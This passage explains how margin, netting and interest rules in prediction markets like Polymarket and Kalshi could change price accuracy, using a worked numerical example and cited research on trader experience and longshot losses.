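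### Who would use the cheaper capital?

Clinton and Huang think that Polymarket's nearly unlimited stakes attract large, risk-seeking speculators whose bets can move a price on their own. DL News gives the example of a trader known as Théo, who had $42 million staked on a Republican win in 2024 and at one point held more than a fifth of the YES shares on Trump. Trump won, so a higher price for him improved Polymarket's Brier score in that race, but one election can't show whether Théo was well informed or lucky.

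Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening. Fans who hope it happens spend $40,000 on YES whatever the price, and better-informed traders spend $60,000 on NO. A YES share and a NO share together cost $1, so the $100,000 buys 100,000 pairs, and YES trades at 40 cents. If a new margin rule lets everyone double their bets, YES still trades at 40 cents. If only the informed traders can use margin, they buy NO until YES falls to 30 cents and then stop. If only the fans can use it, YES rises to 57 cents. In this example, looser margin rules make the price more accurate only if the extra capital goes mainly to the informed traders.

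When the prices of a market's outcomes add up to more than 100%, netting mostly helps the traders who correct them. It frees cash for people who bet against several outcomes, and those bets bring the total down. It frees none for someone who only buys YES on a single favourite candidate. Margin could help traders on either side, and interest on positions helps both.

Kalshi has asked to offer margin only to a few large traders. That might favour good forecasters, since knowledge seems to be concentrated. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that attributes most of the price discovery on Polymarket to a few percent of accounts.

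But size and experience don't reliably identify those accounts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked wallets by how long they had been trading and how much they had traded recently. The most experienced fifth lost 21.6 percent on longshots, compared with 38.3 percent for the least experienced. The most experienced wallets bought so many more longshots, however, that they accounted for 58 percent of the dollars lost on those the buyer apparently never resold.
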